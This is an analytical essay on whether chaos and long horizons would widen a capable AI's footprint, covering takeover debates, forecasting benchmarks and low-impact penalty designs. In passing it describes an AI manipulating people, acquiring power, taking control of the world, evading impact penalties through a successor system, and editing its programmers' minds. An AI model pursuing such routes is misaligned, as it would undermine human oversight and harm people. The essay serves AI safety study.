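If success is worth £1 billion, it is worth spending up to £1,000 on a detail that raises the chance of success by one in a million. With a longer horizon, the outcome depends on more details, and cheaper computing lowers the cost of dealing with each one. A capable system with a distant goal would then have reason to observe or change almost everything within its reach, even if the goal were harmless.

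### Which details are worth the trouble

This argument assumes that Δ*p* is positive for every detail that could change the outcome. But an agent doesn't have a reason to change a detail just because the outcome depends on it. Suppose an agent wants a ship to survive next winter. Waving a fan today will change the winter's storms, but like the gambler who slams the door, the agent can't tell whether the change will help or harm the ship. So Δ*p* is zero, and the agent gains nothing by waving the fan, however much the ship is worth.

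Predictive relevance does give an agent a reason to observe a detail, though for most details the reason weakens as the horizon lengthens. In the game of forecasting whether twenty coins show an even number of heads, reading one coin perfectly helped by only 0.1 percentage points. But a very capable agent might hope to read them all, and the gains grow with each coin it reads. Reading ten coins perfectly raises its chance of a correct forecast from 50.6% to 55%, reading five more raises it to 66%, and reading the last five raises it to 100%. An agent that could read all twenty would therefore have reason to start. This is the best case I know of for the inference, but it applies only to systems with few enough details to measure, which excludes the atmosphere.

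An agent can influence distant outcomes mostly through details that last, such as the wording of a will or a contract. A long horizon therefore gives it more reason to care about laws, records and institutions, and little reason to care about most of what is happening today. It has reason to interfere with much less of the present than the argument from sensitivity to initial conditions predicts, though people may well object more to an AI system that rewrites contracts than to one that stirs the air with fans.

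### Three goals with the same horizon

The size of the footprint also depends on the kind of outcome the agent pursues. Suppose an AI system manages a farm for thirty years, and compare three goals it might have.

An AI system might have an exact future state as its goal, such as 12 millimetres of rain on a particular farm on a given day thirty years from now. For nearly all of that time, disturbing the air would be pointless, because nobody could foresee how that would change the day's rainfall. In the last two weeks or so, the system would have to observe and steer the weather over much of a hemisphere. That region would be no larger than if the day were only a month away. The extra years matter because the system could spend them acquiring the means to control the weather.

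Another goal is a high average wheat yield over the thirty years. If yearly yields vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 tonnes per hectare, their thirty-year average has a standard deviation of only 1.5/√30, or 0.27 tonnes. Better drainage that adds half a tonne per hectare each year is hard to notice in any single year, but it raises the average by nearly twice that standard deviation. The system therefore has reason to look after the drains and the soil, and can ignore the weather in any particular distant year. A longer horizon makes this goal simpler, as long as the climate doesn't change unpredictably.

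The third goal is to keep a quantity within bounds, for example never to let the farm's reservoir run dry. With a 1% risk each year, the chance of at least one failure in thirty years is 26%. To keep the total risk over those thirty years at 1%, the system has to make failure in any one year about thirty times rarer. If each extra metre of depth makes failure ten times rarer, the reservoir has to be 1.5 metres deeper, and one metre more than that for a horizon of 300 years. The extra depth, and with it the system's footprint, grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.

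A deeper reservoir doesn't help if the neighbours divert the river, the council withdraws the water rights or the owner replaces the system. Over thirty years an event like these is likely, and the system would have reason to prevent it by influencing people. I think this is the more serious way a long horizon can widen a system's footprint, and it doesn't depend on chaos.

Unpredictability can add to the pressure on an AI system to change its surroundings, because planning is easier in a predictable world. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner will tend to reduce the chaos around it, and compares this with political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities are simpler than unplanned ones. On this view, an AI system might simplify its surroundings because it couldn't track all their details. The tendency has exceptions, since people also build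 things that rely on chaos, such as dice and industrial mixers.

### Whether long-range planning pays

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that an unpredictable world makes long-range planning less useful. They are responding to the fear that AI systems with their own long-term goals will take control from humanity. For that to happen, they say, such systems would have to exist and also be much more powerful, in several key fields, than AI systems with only short-term goals, because people will have the short-term systems on their side.

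Their main reason for doubting this is that forecasts get worse with distance until they are no better than a simple rule of thumb, so a sophisticated forecaster has a large advantage over a crude one at short range but hardly any at long range. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing with one run entirely by AI. The AI engineers would be extremely useful, since others can judge a bridge design or a piece of software on its merits. An AI chief executive might propose something like a queen sacrifice in chess, which makes sense only as part of a huge tree of moves and replies. The board would have to trust the AI blindly for years, and planning so many moves ahead would be of little use in an unpredictable market anyway.

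As evidence from people, they cite the scores of Swedish men in army entrance tests, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
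| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman take this to show that jobs with longer horizons require less of the skill in which AI will excel, processing information quickly. If that skill were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to rank in the top 0.1% for it, about three standard deviations above the mean.

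The table is weak evidence. Among chief executives, scores rise with company size, even though Barak and Edelman count decisions that involve more people as longer-range. Executives of the largest companies score almost the same as lawyers. We can also infer little about a system far outside the human range from differences among people within about one standard deviation of each other.

They also argue that long-range planners are hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from rewards. If each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.6% of attempts reach a reward that comes after 100 actions, so the system has little to learn from. When they wrote this, reinforcement learning had worked mainly in games, but it has since worked in other areas too.

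A larger gap in the argument is that pursuing a distant goal doesn't require forecasting that far. A company that makes slightly better decisions and so grows 0.2% faster than its rivals every week will, after ten years, be 2.8 times as large relative to them as it was at the start, even if it never looks more than a week ahead. Barak and Edelman could reply that people with short-term AI would make equally good weekly decisions. The disagreement is then about whether keeping people in charge slows a company down or makes its decisions worse, which has little to do with chaos.

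### Ceilings on any intelligence

In 1814, the mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and was uncertain about nothing. Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that chaos rules out anything like this in practice, because it amplifies even the thermal and quantum uncertainty that no intelligence can remove.

On the AI Impacts site, Heninger and Johnson compare three games. Most people learn as children how to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful opponent. Chess can be played much better than humans play it, and computers have done so since 1997. At pinball, better planning helps little. If an error grows tenfold at each pin, even one the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, reaches a centimetre after eight pins. An AI player could still beat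 a human by reacting faster.

AI Impacts focuses mainly on the human brain, where it estimates that the Lyapunov time of chaotic activity is typically less than a second. It infers that even a perfect copy of a brain would soon stop behaving like the original, so a superintelligence couldn't test its lies on the copy to find one that was certain to work. An intricate plan that starts with a slight change in someone's tone of voice and ends with the AI in control of the world would fail for the same reason. AI Impacts adds that people might still be controllable without being predictable, if the controller can make corrections at intervals shorter than the Lyapunov time, which for a brain would mean more than one correction a second.

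I doubt that manipulation requires predicting a person's exact thoughts. A swindler only needs the victim to hand over the money, whatever the victim thinks along the way. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's post similarly commented that people already manipulate each other easily without being superintelligent.

Heninger and Johnson also think Barak and Edelman go too far. Handling a chaotic system well may still take great skill, since it is hard to find good rules of thumb and know when to use them, but chaos reduces the benefit of *additional* intelligence. If companies trade some intelligence for other qualities, such as charisma, that would explain the Swedish scores too. They also want "horizon" to take account of how chaotic a system is, since ten years is a long time for a company but a short time for a planet. They doubt that people with narrow AI could keep up with a superintelligence,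 because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

### Predictable destinations

In the comments on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader replied that people would ask a well-designed AI for plans that solve a problem, not for predictions of unpredictable things, and that it would choose plans that don't depend on such predictions. Another pointed out that good pinball players already do this.

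This reply seems right to me, and it means we can infer less about an agent's power from limits on what it can predict. A general who can't forecast the weather on the day of a battle can bring enough troops to win in rain or sunshine. But robust plans tend to need more resources, so an agent that predicts badly may have more reason to accumulate them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, say they couldn't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17 but could easily predict that it would beat them. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website, they argue that the better an AI system is at steering the real world, the harder its actions are to predict and the easier it is to predict where they will lead.

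Stockfish can be counted on to win at chess partly because it has complete information about the board and chooses each move after its opponent's last one, so it can keep correcting. If it had to write down all its moves before the game, it would lose to a beginner. It also helps that a vast number of final positions count as a win. Nobody could count on Stockfish to deliver checkmate on move 37 with a particular pawn still on the board. The example therefore supports confidence about broad goals that an agent can keep working towards, but not about exact states or systems the agent can barely influence.

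Opponents can also correct their course. Another commenter noted that a small push has little lasting effect on people or machines that keep doing so, and that they can make themselves harder to predict by basing some decisions on random numbers. Against such opponents, correcting quickly may matter more than forecasting further ahead.

### How AI forecasts change with the horizon

If Barak and Edelman are right, the advantage of better forecasters should shrink as the horizon grows. Researchers have recently begun to measure this for AI systems, mostly over weeks and months.

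Several tests use prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that AI forecasts, like market prices, generally improve as the event approaches. Some language models beat the market at longer ranges, but the market was more accurate near the end. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) found the same pattern when ten models made forecasts at five points in the life of each of 150 markets. The models did best relative to the market early on and when the outcome was very uncertain. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* attributes the change to traders taking in news faster than the models near the event, so the models' better early results don't mean that they see further ahead than people do.

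In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) described saved positions from a computer strategy game in words and asked 28 models to forecast quantities such as a country's population or treasury at various later points in the game. The models gave ranges of values, which the researchers scored with the CRPS, the same measure that meteorologists use for ensembles. They then calculated the rank correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy, which is +1 if more capable models are always more accurate and −1 if they are always less accurate. It was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest.

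The more capable models detected growth and raised the top of their forecast range to match. When a war or a collapse ended the growth, their forecasts were further off than those of less capable models. To isolate the cause, the models were tested on simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention stopped them, and the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. With steady linear growth that also ended in a crash, it was +0.61. For real measles outbreaks in American states from 1928 to 1962, it was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead.

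A limit on predictability would not produce this pattern, though the pattern does look like bad news for long-range AI planning. If the available data held no more information about the outcome, every competent forecaster would fall back on past averages, and the correlation would approach zero. A negative correlation means that the better models are making a mistake that the weaker ones avoid. Some of this error is easy to correct. When the researchers told the models which country the COVID-19 figures came from and when the series began, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. The same kind of hint made no difference for hyperinflation. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, but it still extrapolated the trend and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

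How forecasts are scored also matters. On yes-or-no questions about the same strategy game, more capable models did better even at long range, with a correlation of +0.45. A wrong answer to such a question gets the same score whether the forecast was slightly or wildly too high, but the size of the error matters for an agent that has to decide how much to spend on a growing epidemic.

Models also differ in how the horizon affects them. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model the researchers trained for the task scored 56.4 on short horizons and 52.3 on long ones, while GLM-5.3, without that training, scored 48.9 on short horizons and 57.4 on long ones.

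None of this evidence covers the decades that matter for the argument. ForecastBench, a widely used test, includes questions up to ten years ahead, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). But it began only in 2024, so its ten-year questions won't have answers until the mid-2030s. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a system that matched expert human forecasters on ForecastBench, but even a three-year question could not have been settled by then.

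### Limiting side effects when everything has side effects

Some researchers have tried to keep an AI system's footprint small directly, by penalising it for changing the world beyond its task. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the system the goal of maximising

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where *u* is its success at the task, *R* is its impact and μ is the weight of the penalty. To find *R*, the system compares the world as it will be with the world as it would have been if nobody had managed to switch the system on.

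Chaos makes the obvious way of doing this useless. Suppose *R* is the difference in temperature in one town on a day next month, when temperatures typically vary by 4 degrees around their average. Moving a robot arm is enough to give the town entirely different weather by then. The table compares moving the arm with an action that actually warms the town by 3 degrees.

| Action | Average gap between the temperatures with and without it | Change in the expected temperature |
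|---|---|---|
| Moving a robot arm | 4.5 degrees | 0 degrees |
| Warming the town | 5.1 degrees | 3 degrees |

The two actions hardly differ when measured by the gap. If the measure covers every place and every molecule, practically all actions get the same penalty, and subtracting the same number from every option doesn't change which one is best. *Low impact*, an article on this problem, calls one consequence "chaotic permissiveness". If the system will rearrange the whole atmosphere whatever it does, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid rearranging the atmosphere to suit its goals. *Low impact* also warns that the fault could stay hidden during training. A system with a crude model of the world would predict few side effects and act cautiously, but once it learned more physics, the penalty would no longer distinguish between its options.

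Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, Alice wins instead of Bob. They don't want to count this as a high impact, since any number of small things could have changed the result, so they count only effects that the system could predict. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reach the same conclusion from the example of lifting a finger, which changes the weather and eventually who is born.

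The remedy that Armstrong and Levinstein propose is coarse-graining. They would describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty depends on how far the system's presence changes the *probabilities* of their values:

$$R = \max_{w}\,\bigl|P(V_w \mid \text{on}) - P(V_w \mid \text{off})\bigr|,$$

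where *V_w* is the full list of values in a possible world *w*. The robot arm changes the pressure that Dhaka will have next month but not the probability of any particular pressure, so it costs nothing. In effect, the penalty ignores counterfactual dependence and applies to leverage. A system that took over the world could hardly avoid shifting the odds for some of the billions of quantities.

Armstrong and Levinstein admit the measure's main weakness in a footnote. An extremely powerful system could take control of the world and then set all the quantities to any values, including the ones they would probably have had anyway. The measure can only work by stopping the system before it gains that control.

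The formula also has a problem when it compares many quantities at once. Suppose there are just 100, each equally likely to be high or low. Any particular list of values has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. If the system raises the chance of "high" to 60% for every quantity, the most likely list still has a probability of only about 10⁻²², so the penalty is practically zero even though the system has influenced every quantity. Comparing the quantities one at a time would give a penalty of 0.1. Armstrong and Levinstein say that other versions of the formula might work.

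Choosing the quantities is also difficult. Naiff and Goel repeat an objection in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone would be trivial in comparison. No one could calculate the shift over a billion years, which is about 200 Lyapunov times for the inner planets, but the objection holds over ten million years, where the calculation is possible. A list of quantities therefore has to reflect what people care about, which the designers had hoped to avoid specifying.

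*Low impact* raises a different worry, that a system counting only foreseeable effects might release a poison as long as it didn't know who would be harmed. Including total deaths among the quantities it counts would deal with that case, since the system could predict the total without knowing who would die.

Naiff and Goel review another approach, which penalises the system for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. Chaotic effects generally add little to the penalty, because different weather next month is as likely to help with those goals as to hinder them, while acquiring money or power helps with nearly all of them. But the system might avoid the penalty by building a second system that acquires the power instead.

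A penalty on every change can cause the widespread effects it was meant to prevent. *Low impact* describes a system that builds a weather-control network so that its later actions won't disturb the weather, or edits its programmers' minds so that they behave as if it had never acted. Unlike ordinary goals, the penalty gives an agent a reason to care about the unforeseeable effects of moving an arm, because the agent is supposed to prevent any difference between what happens and what would have happened if it hadn't acted.
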